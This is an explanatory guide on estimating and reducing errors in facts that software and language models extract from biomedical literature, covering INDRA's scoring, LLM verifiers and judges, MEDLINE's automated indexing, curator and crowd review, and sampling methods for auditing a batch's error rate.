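One of their examples shows how a systematic error can recur across many papers. A program called Sparser processed ten sentences from ten different papers and extracted from each the statement that the enzyme MAOA binds the enzyme MAOB. All ten extractions were wrong because the papers reported a statistical "association" between the two, and Sparser classified this as physical binding.

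A second program with different weaknesses might not make that mistake, so INDRA's model treats the programs as independent and multiplies their chances of error. At the same rates, two programs that each find one sentence leave an 11% chance of error (0.335 × 0.335), slightly lower than for one program with two sentences. If each finds three sentences, the chance falls to about 0.6%, whereas one program alone cannot get below 5%.

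Multiplying the programs' error rates gives figures that are too low, because the programs share some weaknesses. Four of them matched the wrong gene to the name "TPP1", which is both one gene's official symbol and another's alias. Three treated a statement that attempts "have not identified" a reaction as evidence that the reaction happens.

Whether other programs had found the same fact was still informative. For facts that only Reach had found, a second supporting sentence made an error less likely, but further sentences helped little. A reviewer therefore has good reason to check a fact that one program finds in ten sentences and the others never find.

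For most facts, there is little or no agreement to measure. Of INDRA's roughly 900,000 unique statements, 63% came from a single sentence or database entry, and only 19% had support from more than one program. New facts score lower than well-studied ones even when the software has extracted both correctly, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the graph to find new ideas.

A detailed statement also tends to score lower than a general one, because INDRA counts a sentence about particular MEK and ERK proteins as support for the general statement too, but doesn't count a general sentence as support for the detailed statement. A builder can therefore keep the most specific version of a fact that still meets the threshold.

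Repetition also misleads when papers copy one another. If five authors borrow the same sentence from an earlier paper and the program misreads it, it will probably misread it five times. The formula gives a 5.2% chance of error for five sentences, but the program had only one chance to get it right, so the true figure is closer to 33.5%. Counting papers instead of sentences helps when one author repeats a point, but not when different authors copy each other.

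INDRA's score only estimates whether the software read the papers correctly. Even if it read five papers correctly, all five may cite the same experiment, so a reviewer who wants to know how many authors tested a claim has to read the papers.

### Language models as checkers

A language model can assess the meaning of a sentence, while a formula only counts sentences. Ming and colleagues built this kind of check into ANCHOR-RE, which they tested with GPT-5 and published in August 2026. One part, the *Decider*, proposes a relation, and another, the *Verifier*, can reject it.

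The Decider uses solved examples and database entries to answer. It must quote the words that express the relation, give a brief explanation and choose a label, which can be "no relation".

The Verifier works from a list of known mistakes. To build this list, the researchers ran the model on training sentences with known answers and collected the cases in which it had reported a relation that wasn't there. A language model then turned these cases into general rules, phrased as questions, for each type of relation. The researchers also gave it correct answers so that it could avoid rules that would reject them. They tried successive versions of the list on separate data and kept the one with the best F1.

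When the Decider reports a relation, the Verifier checks it against the rules for that type of relation. If any rule applies, the Verifier changes the answer to "no relation". It never checks pairs for which the Decider found no relation, so it can remove false facts but can't recover missed ones.

With GPT-5, F1 rose over a plain prompt by 0.11 on drug interactions, but by only 0.02 on SemRep's test collection and 0.004 on relations between chemicals and proteins. These gains come from the examples, the database entries and the Verifier together. On SemRep's material, precision stayed below 0.60, so many false facts passed the rules. This may be partly because the rules come from errors in the training sentences and don't cover new kinds of mistakes.

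At the 31% error rate measured on the 2026 abstracts, checking every reported relation at $2 each would be worthwhile if a wrong fact cost users more than about $6.50 ($2 / 0.31).

An *LLM judge* is a large language model that grades another system's output. To check an extracted fact, a builder would typically give the judge the fact, the evidence passage and a list of criteria, and ask whether the passage supports the fact. LLM judges are appealing because they cost less than human reviewers. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2026 study, puts the cost of human assessment at $5 to $10 per answer in recent work. The study compared LLM judges with clinicians in Rwanda and found that they matched on only a minority of the criteria.

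Judges also tend to overrate answers. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a test of medical question answering in Bangla, a judge gave GPT-5-Mini's answers 80% while human assessors gave them 58%. It overrated all eight models tested in standard Bangla. Subtracting a fixed amount from the judge's scores would not correct them, because the judge also ranked the answers differently from the physicians. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.41 to 0.53, depending on the measure, where 1 would mean the same order. The researchers suggest that the judge was rewarding fluent, confident writing and overlooking omissions and subtle errors.

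Two reviews found other weaknesses in LLM judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that judges of clinical summaries were poor at spotting invented facts, and that judges sometimes misdescribed the answer they were grading or made up flaws in it. They may also be biased when they grade a model from their own family. Performance got worse and costs rose when evaluators moved from English to Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) adds that scores can be unstable when a judge grades one answer at a time, and that the order of the answers may affect the result when it compares two.

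Most of this evidence concerns long answers and summaries. Comparing one triple with one sentence is a narrower task, and judges may well be better at it. A builder can test this by running the judge on facts that people have already graded, including many wrong ones.

Suppose such a test shows that a judge flags 60% of wrong facts and 10% of correct ones. These rates are invented, but the starting error rate of 31% is the one from the 2026 abstracts. Of 1,000 facts:

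- The judge flags 255, of which 186 are wrong and 69 correct.
- It passes 745, of which 124 are wrong and 621 correct.

People now have a quarter as many facts to check, but 17% of the facts that the judge passed are wrong. A judge like this saves work only when errors are fairly cheap. If an error costs $8 and a check costs $2, a fact is worth checking only if its chance of error is above 25%, so the builder can leave the passed facts unchecked. If an error costs $20, the threshold drops to 10%, and people need to check the passed facts as well.

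### How the National Library of Medicine chose

The largest example of selective review comes from a related task, labelling articles by subject. The US National Library of Medicine labels the articles in MEDLINE, the main part of PubMed, with terms from a standard vocabulary, Medical Subject Headings. Each label amounts to a small extracted fact, such as "this article is about asthma", which people use to find the article.

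People used to choose the labels, with software making suggestions from 2002. *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts* (Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the work took two to three months and cost about $10 per article. At that rate, labelling the nearly 1.3 million indexed records added in 2023 would have cost about $13 million. The National Library of Medicine (2024) reported in an office-hours talk that the backlog had once passed 850,000 articles. Since April 2022, software has labelled every new MEDLINE article, usually within a day.

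At first, people checked everything that the software had labelled. The National Library of Medicine's *MEDLINE 2022 Initiative* (2021) describes how the Library then limited review to certain groups, such as articles about genes and proteins. By 2024, about a third of the articles still received human review, according to the National Library of Medicine's *MTIX* (2024). The Library chooses them mainly by how much a wrong label would matter. Curators review clinical trials and systematic reviews because searchers often filter for them, and genes and proteins because they are among the most frequent search topics. Review generally follows within two weeks, so a wrong label can be public before anyone checks it.

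Until April 2024, the Library did this with MTIA, a program that worked from a dictionary and hand-written rules. Its successor, MTIX, is a neural network trained on millions of articles, most of them labelled by people. When the Library compared both programs' output with human labels, MTIX had slightly higher precision than MTIA (76% against 74%) and much higher recall (72% against 49%).

Some of the remaining disagreements were matters of judgment, because two people often label the same article differently. The Library therefore asked its indexers to re-examine 185 articles, with access to the full text. They judged almost two thirds of MTIX's extra labels to be at least as good as the original ones, and only 12% to be wrong. The Library says these errors make up 5% of all MTIX's labels, but 12% of the extra labels would be between 3% and 4% of the total. The omissions were more serious,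 because almost two thirds of the missing labels were for concepts that MTIX had missed entirely, and even with generous scoring its recall was only 70%.

Outsiders found a similar but worse pattern in MTIA. Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, a group of Canadian librarians, examined 711 records from early 2023 that no person had reviewed. They could identify these because MEDLINE marks each record's labels as "automated" or "curated". The labels were inadequate in 47% of the records, and 43% of the records were missing a significant concept. MTIA also added some odd labels, such as "Copper" for an article that abbreviated "chronic urticaria", a skin condition, as CU.

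Wilson (2025), in *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree*, looked at one label, *Malus*, the genus of apple trees. Of 1,705 articles that software had given this label without human review, 135 (7.9%) were about something else, such as bad apples or the company Apple. The 82 labels that MTIX had assigned were all correct. Wilson's figures show that earlier software made the 135 errors, although Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025*, attribute them to MTIX. MTIX may still make this mistake occasionally, since a program with a 3% error rate would have about an 8% chance of getting 82 in a row right.

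A low average error rate can hide very high rates for particular labels. *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs*, from July 2026, reports that 46.7% of articles labelled as adaptive clinical trials, a specialised design, were labelled wrongly. For "Overdiagnosis", a label introduced in 2021, the figure was 26.8%. Human indexers had wrongly labelled only about 5% of articles as randomised controlled trials, a common and well-understood type. The first two figures don't separate human from automated mistakes, but they suggest that reviewers should check rare and new labels as well as popular ones.

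New labels are a particular problem for MTIX because it learns from examples, and the Library's staff no longer label large numbers of articles by hand. For new labels, they have gone back to word matching and hand-written rules, much like those in MTIA. Any builder who cuts back on human review may also run short of examples, since the verdicts used to train a classifier or test a judge have to come from people.

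The Library's choice was probably right for its purpose. A missing label hinders searchers, but so did a delay of up to three months, and they can still find the article by the words in its title or abstract. The weak point is the two thirds of articles that no curator sees. The Library runs its own tests, but it also depends on users to report mistakes, and people rarely report an article they didn't find. An independent check of MTIX on a large random sample was under way in June 2026. *Assessing the performance of the National Library of Medicine's Medical Text Indexer* (Amar-Zifkin and Landry, 2026) described its design but had no results yet.

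## How an expert checks one extracted fact

After a database builder decides which facts need review, a curator compares each in turn with its paper. Checking a simple fact takes a few minutes. The curator starts with the quickest checks, because a fact that fails one may need no further work.

### The steps, with one fact as an example

LocText is a program that extracts from papers where in the cell each protein is located. Cejuela, Vinchurkar and colleagues report in *LocText* (2018) that the program gave the abbreviation "FIP3" in three abstracts the identifier Q9Y6K9, which belongs to the protein NF-kappa-B essential modulator. In all three abstracts, "FIP3" meant a different protein, Rab11 family-interacting protein 3, whose identifier is O75154.

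That mistake is real, but this example sentence is invented: "Here we show by fluorescence microscopy that FIP3 localises to recycling endosomes in HeLa cells." Recycling endosomes are small compartments that return material to the cell's surface. The software extracts from the example sentence the fact that NF-kappa-B essential modulator is located in the recycling endosome.

The curator first opens the evidence passage and checks that it mentions both the protein and the location. Without a passage, the curator would have to search the whole paper, and some groups reject facts that lack one. *A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence* (2026) describes a system that rejects an annotation if any statement in it lacks a source passage. The FIP3 fact has a passage, so the curator continues.

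Next, the curator decides whether the authors are reporting their own result or giving background. "Here we show" introduces a result, while "it is known" points to earlier work. LocText linked the protein Cx43 to microtubules, the fibres along which cells move cargo, because of a sentence that began "Although it is known that Cx43 hemichannels are transported along microtubules". A curator could look for the paper that reported the original experiment and cite that instead. Cejuela and colleagues counted LocText's proposal as wrong for a different reason: the sentence doesn't establish that the protein is or acts in microtubules.

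The curator then opens the database entry behind each identifier and, in doing so, catches the FIP3 mistake. The passage looks fine, because the authors did find FIP3 in recycling endosomes. But the entry for Q9Y6K9 is named NF-kappa-B essential modulator, and nothing in the passage suggests that the authors studied that protein.

The expert also has to check the species. HeLa cells and both candidate proteins are human, so there is no problem here. In another case, researchers had written that three rice proteins, including OsACBP2, are in the cytosol (the fluid inside a cell), compared with only one in thale cress, AtACBP6. LocText gave OsACBP2 the identifier of the thale cress protein ACBP2. The resulting fact placed ACBP2 in the cytosol of thale cress, although the researchers had implied that it is not there.

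Next, the curator compares the relation and its direction with the passage. "Localises to" gives a location, and an endosome can't be located in a protein, so the direction is clear. Relations between drugs and diseases need more care. Curators at the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database (CTD) choose between two codes, M for a marker or mechanism of the disease and T for a treatment. Choosing the wrong one could record a drug's side effect as its medical use.

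If the passage leaves a question open, the curator reads the rest of the abstract and then the full text. Here the open question is which FIP3 the authors studied. The introduction may spell out the name, or the methods section may identify the antibody. In a large CTD project with the drug company Pfizer, curators needed the full text for 21% of the drug–disease articles they curated, and took 33% of the facts from it (Davis, Wiegers and colleagues, 2013, *A CTD–Pfizer collaboration*). Curators need the full text most often for facts about genes, because they may have to work out the species and the exact gene from details such as DNA sequences.

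The expert then turns to the *evidence code*, a short label for the kind of evidence behind a fact. In the Gene Ontology, a protein's location seen under the microscope gets the code IDA, for "inferred from direct assay". A gene's function worked out from the effects of disabling the gene gets IMP, for "inferred from mutant phenotype". Users can filter by these codes, for example to leave out facts that no experiment supports directly. CTD's curators record similar details in another form, including whether the researchers worked with living animals or in the test tube.

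The curator can now accept, correct or reject the fact. Rejecting it would lose a true result, so the curator replaces the identifier and records why:

| Field | Software's proposal | Curator's record |
|---|---|---|
| Protein | Q9Y6K9, NF-kappa-B essential modulator | O75154, Rab11 family-interacting protein 3 |
| Location | Recycling endosome | Recycling endosome |
| Species | Human | Human |
| Evidence code | None | IDA |
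| Verdict | None | Corrected |
| Reason | None | Two proteins share the abbreviation FIP3; the introduction gives the full name |

Writing down why an extracted fact is wrong takes a few seconds and helps curators check other facts. For example, LocText misread the abbreviation FIP3 in three abstracts. A curator who records that cause can search for every other fact with the same abbreviation. Wood and colleagues recommend collecting rejected AI suggestions systematically, because curators can use them to find recurring mistakes. They also recommend recording the facts that curators had to add because the software missed them.

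Three verdicts may be too few for facts already in a database. *Using Agentic AI to Review GO Standard Annotations* (2025) describes AI agents that re-examine entries in the Gene Ontology, choose among six actions and give a reason for each choice. Besides keeping, changing or removing an entry, an agent can mark it as too general or indirect, mark it as valid but peripheral, or propose a missing entry.

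### One curator, two curators or a panel

Using a single curator costs the least, but the results depend on the curator. In *Text mining and manual curation of chemical-gene-disease networks* (2009), Wiegers, Davis and colleagues gave three CTD curators the same 112 articles. All three agreed on whether an article was worth curating for 77% of the articles. On average, 91% of the facts a curator recorded were correct, but a curator found only 71% of the facts in the articles. The slowest curator took 31 minutes per usable article, while the fastest took 11 and also had the highest precision and recall.

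Both averages are probably too high. The lead curator examined only the facts on which the three disagreed, so a mistake that all three made would have counted as correct. Recall covered only the articles that a curator had chosen to curate, so wrongly skipping a whole article did not lower it.

Two curators working independently will miss fewer facts than one. If each misses 29% of the facts and their misses are unrelated, both will miss about 8% of them (0.29 × 0.29), and together they will find about 92%. The real gain would be smaller, since a fact that is hard for one curator to spot is likely to be hard for the other. An adjudicator, usually a more senior curator, settles their disagreements. For the 112 articles, reading time would rise from about 25 hours to 50, plus the adjudicator's time.

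These curators were looking for facts themselves. When software has already proposed a fact, a second curator is mainly useful for catching a wrong fact that the first would have let through. This only works if neither curator sees the other's verdict. Double review makes most sense for facts where an error would have serious consequences, and for test sets, where every mistake distorts the scores of the software tested on them. Disagreements are also useful because they show where the guidelines are unclear.

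In CIViC, a public database of genetic variants in cancer, anyone with an account can submit a summary of the evidence in a paper, but an editor has to accept it, and editors can't accept their own submissions. This lets volunteers do much of the reading while a smaller group controls what enters the database. It takes less work than having two people curate every paper from scratch, but an editor is less independent than a second curator because the editor starts from the first person's summary.

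ClinGen, a programme funded by the US National Institutes of Health, has panels of specialists assess whether particular genes and variants cause disease. For a link between a gene and a disease, curators collect the published evidence and score it, with up to 12 points for genetic evidence and up to 6 for experiments. The panel then reviews the score and agrees on a classification, such as "definitive" or "limited". Panels are slow and need scarce experts, but they can judge whether the evidence as a whole shows that a gene causes a disease, which nobody can decide by checking one passage. Doctors use these classifications to interpret patients' genetic tests, so the time and expertise are easier to justify than they would be for a list of ideas to test in the laboratory.

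### Crowd workers

Crowd workers cost far less than curators and are quick to recruit. For *Hybrid curation of gene–mutation relations combining automated extraction and crowdsourcing*, Burger, Doughty and colleagues (2014) hired them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Software found the genes and mutations in 275 abstracts and combined them into 1,078 possible pairs, about 35% of which were correct. Workers saw an abstract with one gene and one mutation highlighted, and judged whether the abstract described the two as related.

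The researchers accepted only workers who had good ratings from earlier jobs and got at least four out of five test questions right. Five workers judged each pair, at 7 cents per judgment. A fifth of the questions in the main task had known answers, and a formula gave more weight to workers who did well on those.

Weighting and combining the workers' votes raised agreement with the experts' answers to 85%, from an average of 74% for a single worker. Always answering "no" would have scored 66%. The three busiest workers often disagreed with one another, with kappas between 0.26 and 0.48, so it would be risky for a builder to rely on any one of them.

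Burger and colleagues wanted precision of at least 90% and recall of at least 70%, roughly what expert curators achieve. Recall reached 78.8%, but precision was only 71.9%. One cause was that the software had taken the positions of 120 mutations from numbers elsewhere in the text, and got 82 of them wrong. When the researchers left these 120 mutations out, precision rose to 82.3% and recall fell to 71.4%. They estimated that the work would then cost $0.76 per abstract if they dismissed poor workers early.

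Of the 68 remaining false facts, the researchers attributed only 10 to bad judgments by the workers. In 21 others, the software had chosen the wrong gene identifier, which the workers never saw. In another 23, the mutation wasn't human, and nobody had told the workers to exclude those. Without those 44 errors, precision would have been 93% (317 / 341), above the goal.

The crowd could therefore judge fairly well whether a passage supported a relation, but it had no opportunity to check the identifiers. A builder could divide the work the same way, with crowd workers judging the passages and curators checking the identifiers in whatever the crowd accepts. Burger and colleagues also suggest an expert review at the end, since checking a proposed relation is much faster than finding one.

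### What review achieved in three projects

Pfizer wanted a reference set of harmful drug effects to help predict which new compounds would be toxic. Its software searched abstracts for more than 1,200 drugs in connection with damage to the heart, nervous system, kidneys or liver, and selected 88,629 articles. Five CTD curators went through them in about a year and recorded 254,173 facts. They saw the terms the software had picked out but also recorded other relevant chemicals, genes and diseases, so in practice they were curating from scratch with help in finding papers.

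The curators rejected 31% of the articles because these contained nothing to curate, down from 40% before they had text mining. The rate was 34% for articles about drugs and diseases but 7% for articles about drugs and *phenotypes*, which here means biological changes short of a disease, such as lower blood pressure. The rate for phenotypes was probably lower because the search for them was much stricter. The software selected an article only if the drug, a suitable verb and the phenotype appeared in that order, with at most two words between them.

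These are shares of articles, so they don't measure the error rate of extracted facts. The share of terms that the curators used is a slightly closer measure. They used 78% of the phenotypes, 56% of the drugs and 40% of the diseases that Pfizer's software supplied. Not all the unused terms were misreadings, since an article may mention a disease without reporting that the drug causes or treats it.

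Curators spent an average of 5.5 minutes on each drug–disease article and 15.9 minutes on each drug–phenotype article. The total was about 9,900 hours, or 2.3 minutes per recorded fact, including time spent on rejected articles, emails and meetings. Three minutes per fact is therefore a reasonable planning figure for simple relations. Curators got faster with practice, as drug–disease articles had taken them 10.3 minutes each in the first weeks.

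Cejuela and colleagues checked 60 protein locations that LocText had extracted and that were missing from Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part of UniProt. They took 20 each from research on humans, yeast and thale cress, and found 46 correct (77%), with 65% correct for human proteins and 85% for yeast. The check took three hours, or 20 facts an hour. They calculate that one person could add about 120 new protein locations to UniProt in a working day.

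A curator would probably add fewer facts. The researchers checked only facts that LocText had found in exactly three abstracts. LocText was more reliable on facts it found more often, and only 10% of the facts about human proteins appeared in three or more abstracts. The reviewers had also built the software and had no training as curators, so a professional might have been stricter. Half of the 14 wrong facts involved the wrong protein, as with FIP3, and a reviewer who read the passages without opening the database entries could easily have accepted them.

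**GOFlowLLM** (Green, Ontiveros-Palacios and colleagues, 2026), which Wood and colleagues call GO-Flow, extracts facts about microRNAs, small RNA molecules that silence genes. It uses an open language model, QwQ-32B, to work through the Gene Ontology's flowchart for curating these facts, one question at a time. One question is whether the study used a reporter assay, a laboratory test that shows whether a microRNA acts on its target. The model answers yes or no and copies out the text that supports its decision. The software lets it copy only words that are in the paper, so it can't invent a quotation.

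The model processed 6,996 articles in 58 hours and proposed 2,538 annotations from 1,785 of them. Wood and colleagues report 1,826 annotations for the same set of articles, perhaps from an earlier version of the results. Curators checked 60 of the articles, chosen at random, and agreed with the chosen term in 52 (86.7%).

The model labelled ten of the articles with the term for a microRNA blocking translation, the step in which the cell makes protein from RNA, and only five of those labels were right. For the other two terms, 47 of 50 labels were right. Most mistakes came from misreading a test that measures RNA levels. Curators short of time could check every translation label and only a sample of the others.

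Reviewing an article took 5 to 10 minutes, compared with about 30 minutes for curating it by hand. This saves 67% to 83% of the time, so the 80% that Wood and colleagues estimate is near the top of the range. At this speed, curators could review all 1,785 articles in 150 to 300 hours.

Much of the saving came from not opening the paper. In most cases the curators decided from the model's reasoning and the passages it had copied. That is risky if the model has missed something, and a curator who sees its answer first may be inclined to agree. Some papers described the required RNA test in full only in supplementary files, which the software couldn't read. The task was also unusually standardised. It covered three of the Gene Ontology's roughly 26,000 terms for biological processes, and Green and colleagues expect their method to struggle with new biology.

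### Showing the source beside each value

*From archive to resource* (Vieira-Vieira, Schneider Chernov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach that the drug companies Bayer and Roche took to their own archives of animal toxicology reports. Two systems extract details such as whether the animals had fasted before a blood test. With each value, the software returns the exact text it relied on, the page number and the section name. Curators therefore spent less time searching and could see why a value was wrong.

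Sometimes the model had relied on a section that didn't contain the answer, often because the software had dropped the right section earlier. In some cases the software had left out the title page, which gave the laboratory's name and location. At other times, the model had found the right text but misinterpreted it. For example, it took "Mauritian cynomolgus monkeys" as naming the animals' supplier, when the phrase only gave their origin.

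These errors need different fixes. Clearer instructions may stop the model from confusing an origin with a supplier, but they won't help if the title page is missing. A curator who saw only a wrong value would have to search the report to find out which problem caused it.

In the final test, on 39 Bayer reports the team hadn't used for development, precision averaged 95% and recall 99% across 28 types of information. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the team combined the extracted values with entries already in Bayer's database and counted partial matches as correct. Another caveat is that an LLM did the grading, although it had experts' answers to compare with.

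Bayer's extraction time fell from 25 minutes per report to 1.6 minutes, but the second figure doesn't include human review. If a curator then spent 15 seconds checking each of the 44 values in a report, that would add 11 minutes, and the total would still be about half the original time.

### The rule that a curator must approve

As far as Wood and colleagues knew in January 2026, the core biological databases still had people check AI-extracted facts before entering them. The Gene Ontology formally requires this, and a trained curator must check the evidence and confirm that the fact meets the Gene Ontology's own standards. Green and colleagues considered about 90% accuracy too low to enter facts without review. They put their annotations on the website of RNAcentral, a database of RNA molecules, clearly labeled as extracted by a language model.

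Review is looser for prose summaries. According to Wood and colleagues, RNAcentral offers over 4,600 summaries of research on particular RNAs. A language model wrote them, and a language model also checked them against their source sentences. A mistake in a summary can mislead a reader, but other databases are less likely to copy it automatically than a mistake in a structured fact.

The word "trained" in the rule is important. The Gene Ontology and several similar projects tested language models on writing definitions for new terms. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Gene Ontology Consortium, 2025) reports that some definitions were plausible but subtly wrong, and that only the more expert curators noticed. Approval by someone without that expertise offers much less protection. In *A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence*, for example, the person who reviewed the AI's drafts was an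 expert in curating genomic data but not in genetics. Such a reviewer can see whether a passage supports a statement, but might not notice that the AI has misunderstood an experiment.

AI has become better at some of the harder tasks since January, when Wood and colleagues wrote that nobody had published an example of software extracting detailed, standardised phenotypes with suitable evidence. In May, *Frontier LLM-based agents can overcome the ontology curation bottleneck for natural phenotypes* (2026) reported that AI agents had described the traits of species in standard terms about as well as trained curators working from the same papers and guide. The agents' answers differed from the reference set no more than trained curators differed from one another, which still leaves room for error. Two other models failed to complete the task, and their faults included making up identifiers.

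Researchers have also begun to release large datasets without having a curator approve each entry. For *Affinage* (July 2026), an expert first decided what should count as evidence. One language model then read the abstracts about each gene, and another combined the findings into a description of what the gene does. The team ran the software once across the genome and released the results with citations. This approach covers far more genes than curators could, but a flaw in the expert's instructions may cause the same mistake in thousands of entries.

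Affinage is a new resource outside the core databases, which seem to have kept the rule so far. The Gene Ontology uses an AI agent to research and draft new terms, but it was still evaluating that agent in late 2025. It excludes gene functions that AI has predicted from protein sequences, because the predictions aren't yet precise enough.

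## Measuring the error rate of a batch before release

If a team can't have a curator approve every fact, it can still check a random sample before releasing a batch. A few hundred judgments are usually enough to estimate the error rate to within a few percentage points, however large the batch is. The team can then release, repair or reject the batch.

### Defining an error and setting a limit

Reviewers need a written definition of an error before they start, because the definition can change the measured error rate more than sampling variation does. Mallory and colleagues found from 62% to 83% of the same 264 facts correct, depending on how strictly they judged.

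The main choice is whether a fact counts as correct when it matches its source or when it matches reality. In *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2019) count a triple as correct if it agrees with the real world, and ask their annotators to look for evidence in several sources. Someone testing extraction software would instead compare the triple with the passage it was extracted from.

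The definition of an error should also settle borderline cases. In *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality*, Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello (2026) measured how accurately software had matched names in abstracts about the gut and the brain to identifiers in a vocabulary. They counted an identifier as wrong if it belonged to another concept or if it was too general and the vocabulary had a more specific one. Their reviewers recorded the two faults separately, so a user who accepts general terms could recalculate the error rate without counting the second fault.

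The acceptable error rate depends on what checks and errors cost. If a check costs $2 and a wrong fact costs users $20, as in the invented example earlier, the limit for accepting facts unchecked is 10%. The team should set the limit before anyone sees the results, so that no one is tempted to change it.

The sample should come from the batch exactly as users will receive it, after any filtering and merging. Reviewers shouldn't see the confidence scores, and two of them should judge each item in at least part of the sample so that the team can report their agreement as a kappa. The calculations below treat the verdicts as correct, but real verdicts need a correction for reviewers' mistakes.

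### Calculating the rate and its uncertainty

Suppose reviewers find 32 errors in 400 facts, a rate of 8%. Another sample of 400 would probably give a slightly different figure. The *Wilson interval* is a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the sample. For an observed rate *p* in *n* facts, with *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval:

- Midpoint = (*p* + *z*²/(2*n*)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*) = 0.0848 / 1.0096 ≈ 0.084
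- Half-width = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*) = 1.96 × 0.0138 / 1.0096 ≈ 0.027

The interval runs from about 5.7% to 11.1%. In a batch of 100,000 facts, that means between 5,700 and 11,100 errors.

Many people use the simpler Wald interval, *p* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here it gives 5.3% to 10.7%, which is close enough. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy* (Marchesin and Silvello, 2024) shows that it fails when errors are rare. In one example, a user samples 30 facts from a graph that is 90% accurate and finds all 30 correct. The Wald interval then has zero width, as if the graph were certain to have no errors, while the Wilson interval extends to an error rate of up to 11%.

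They also ran 1,000 simulated audits on a set of general facts that was 99% accurate. Only 20% of the Wald intervals contained the true accuracy, although 95% should have. The Wilson intervals met the 95% target. Auditors of curated databases, where errors should be rare, therefore have good reason to use Wilson's formula.

A batch can contain errors even if a sample from it has none. If 1% of the facts were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean sample of 300 is therefore compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1%, or 1,000 errors in a batch of 100,000. For a sample with no errors, dividing 3 by the number of facts checked gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. By that rule, a team would need to check 3,000 facts and find no errors to rule out an error rate above 0.1%.

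The sample size needed for a margin of error *e* is roughly *p*(1 − *p*)*z*²/*e*². At an error rate of 10%, the team would have to judge about:

- 140 facts for a margin of 5 percentage points
- 380 facts for 3 points
- 3,460 facts for 1 point

The formula for the sample size doesn't include the size of the batch. When Gao and colleagues simulated audits of graphs with 26 million to 130 million triples, the effort required stayed nearly the same. The sample size does depend on the error rate, and is largest when half the batch is wrong.

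### Releasing, repairing or rejecting the batch

With a limit of 10%, the team releases the batch if the whole interval is below 10%, and repairs or rejects it if the whole interval is above. If the interval includes 10%, the reviewers need to judge more facts. For example, 32 errors in 400 facts would require more review, because the true rate could be as high as 11.1%. If the reviewers judged another 600 facts and the rate stayed at 8%, the interval would narrow to between 6.5% and 9.8%, and the team could release the batch.

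*A chart review process aided by natural language processing* (2025) describes a stopping rule for checking an algorithm that searched claims data for cases of intentional self-harm. Reviewers read patients' charts until the 95% interval for precision was either entirely above 75%, which was good enough, or entirely below it, which made further review pointless.

A team that recalculates the interval after every few facts, and stops as soon as the batch passes, gives a bad batch many chances to pass by luck. Deciding in advance how often to recalculate is safer.

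Correcting the 32 errors in the sample would hardly help, since a batch of 100,000 facts would still contain about 8,000 errors. To repair the batch, the team has to find out what caused the errors, such as a misread abbreviation, and correct or remove every fact with the same problem. It then needs a new sample, because the repair was designed to fix the errors in the old one.

Filtering out errors can also remove too many correct results. Punyala, Lankapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Aggregation and analysis of indication-symptom relationships for drugs approved in the USA*, used text mining to link diseases to their symptoms. A physician judged 200 random pairs and found 87 wrong, so precision was only 57%. The researchers then scored each pair by how often the disease and symptom occurred together and how few other diseases shared the symptom. The best threshold raised precision to only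 65%. In the sample, that threshold removed 75 of the 87 wrong pairs but also 90 of the 113 correct ones.

### When an average hides a bad relation type

An overall error rate of 8% can conceal a much worse rate for one kind of fact. Imagine that 90% of a batch consists of "associated with" facts and 10% of "causes" facts. In a *stratified sample*, the team draws a separate random sample from each group, here 200 facts from each:

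| Relation (invented figures) | Share of batch | Errors in 200 | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated with | 90% | 10 | 5% | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| Causes | 10% | 70 | 35% | 28.7% to 41.8% |

The overall error rate is the average of the rates for associations and causal facts, weighted by their shares of the batch: 0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 35% = 8%. Pooling the sample would overstate it at 20% (80 errors in 400), because causal facts make up half the sample but only a tenth of the batch. With a limit of 10%, the team could release the associations and hold back the causal facts.

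A simple random sample of 400 would include about 40 causal facts, which might be enough to raise suspicion. If only 1% of the batch were causal, the sample would include about four. Stratifying here widens the margin of error for the overall rate only slightly, from 2.7 to 2.8 percentage points.

The results of Punyala and colleagues show how large such differences can be. Besides the text-mined pairs, they had 1,317 pairs extracted by hand from MedlinePlus, a US government health website. The physician found 98% of a sample of these correct, and 99% of a sample of pairs that came from both sources. The average precision of the whole collection, weighted by the size of each group, is about 62%. A team that knew only this figure might reject the MedlinePlus pairs along with the rest.

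Martinelli and colleagues stratified by the type of entity named. They estimated overall accuracy at 91.5%, with 97.9% (±10.8 points) for bacteria and microbiomes and 85.1% (±8.7 points) for chemicals and genes. With margins this wide, the real difference between the two groups could be small. The interval for bacteria and microbiomes also extends past 100%, a problem that Wilson's formula avoids.

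Teams can also stratify by extraction program, species or number of supporting sentences, but each extra group needs its own sample. Judging 200 facts for each of 20 relation types would take 200 hours at three minutes per fact. A first round of 50 per type would take 50 hours and would still be enough to reveal an error rate of 35%. Reviewers could then judge more facts of the types that seemed to have high error rates.

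### Sampling heavily used facts more

Users look up some facts far more than others, so an error in a popular fact misleads more people. Suppose a batch has 10,000 facts and 500 of them account for 60% of lookups. A simple random sample of 400 would contain only about 20 of those 500.

The team could instead judge 200 popular facts and 200 others. If reviewers found 4 errors among the popular facts (2%) and 20 among the others (10%), there would be two error rates to report:

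- Per fact: 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.6%
- Per lookup: 0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 10% = 5.2%

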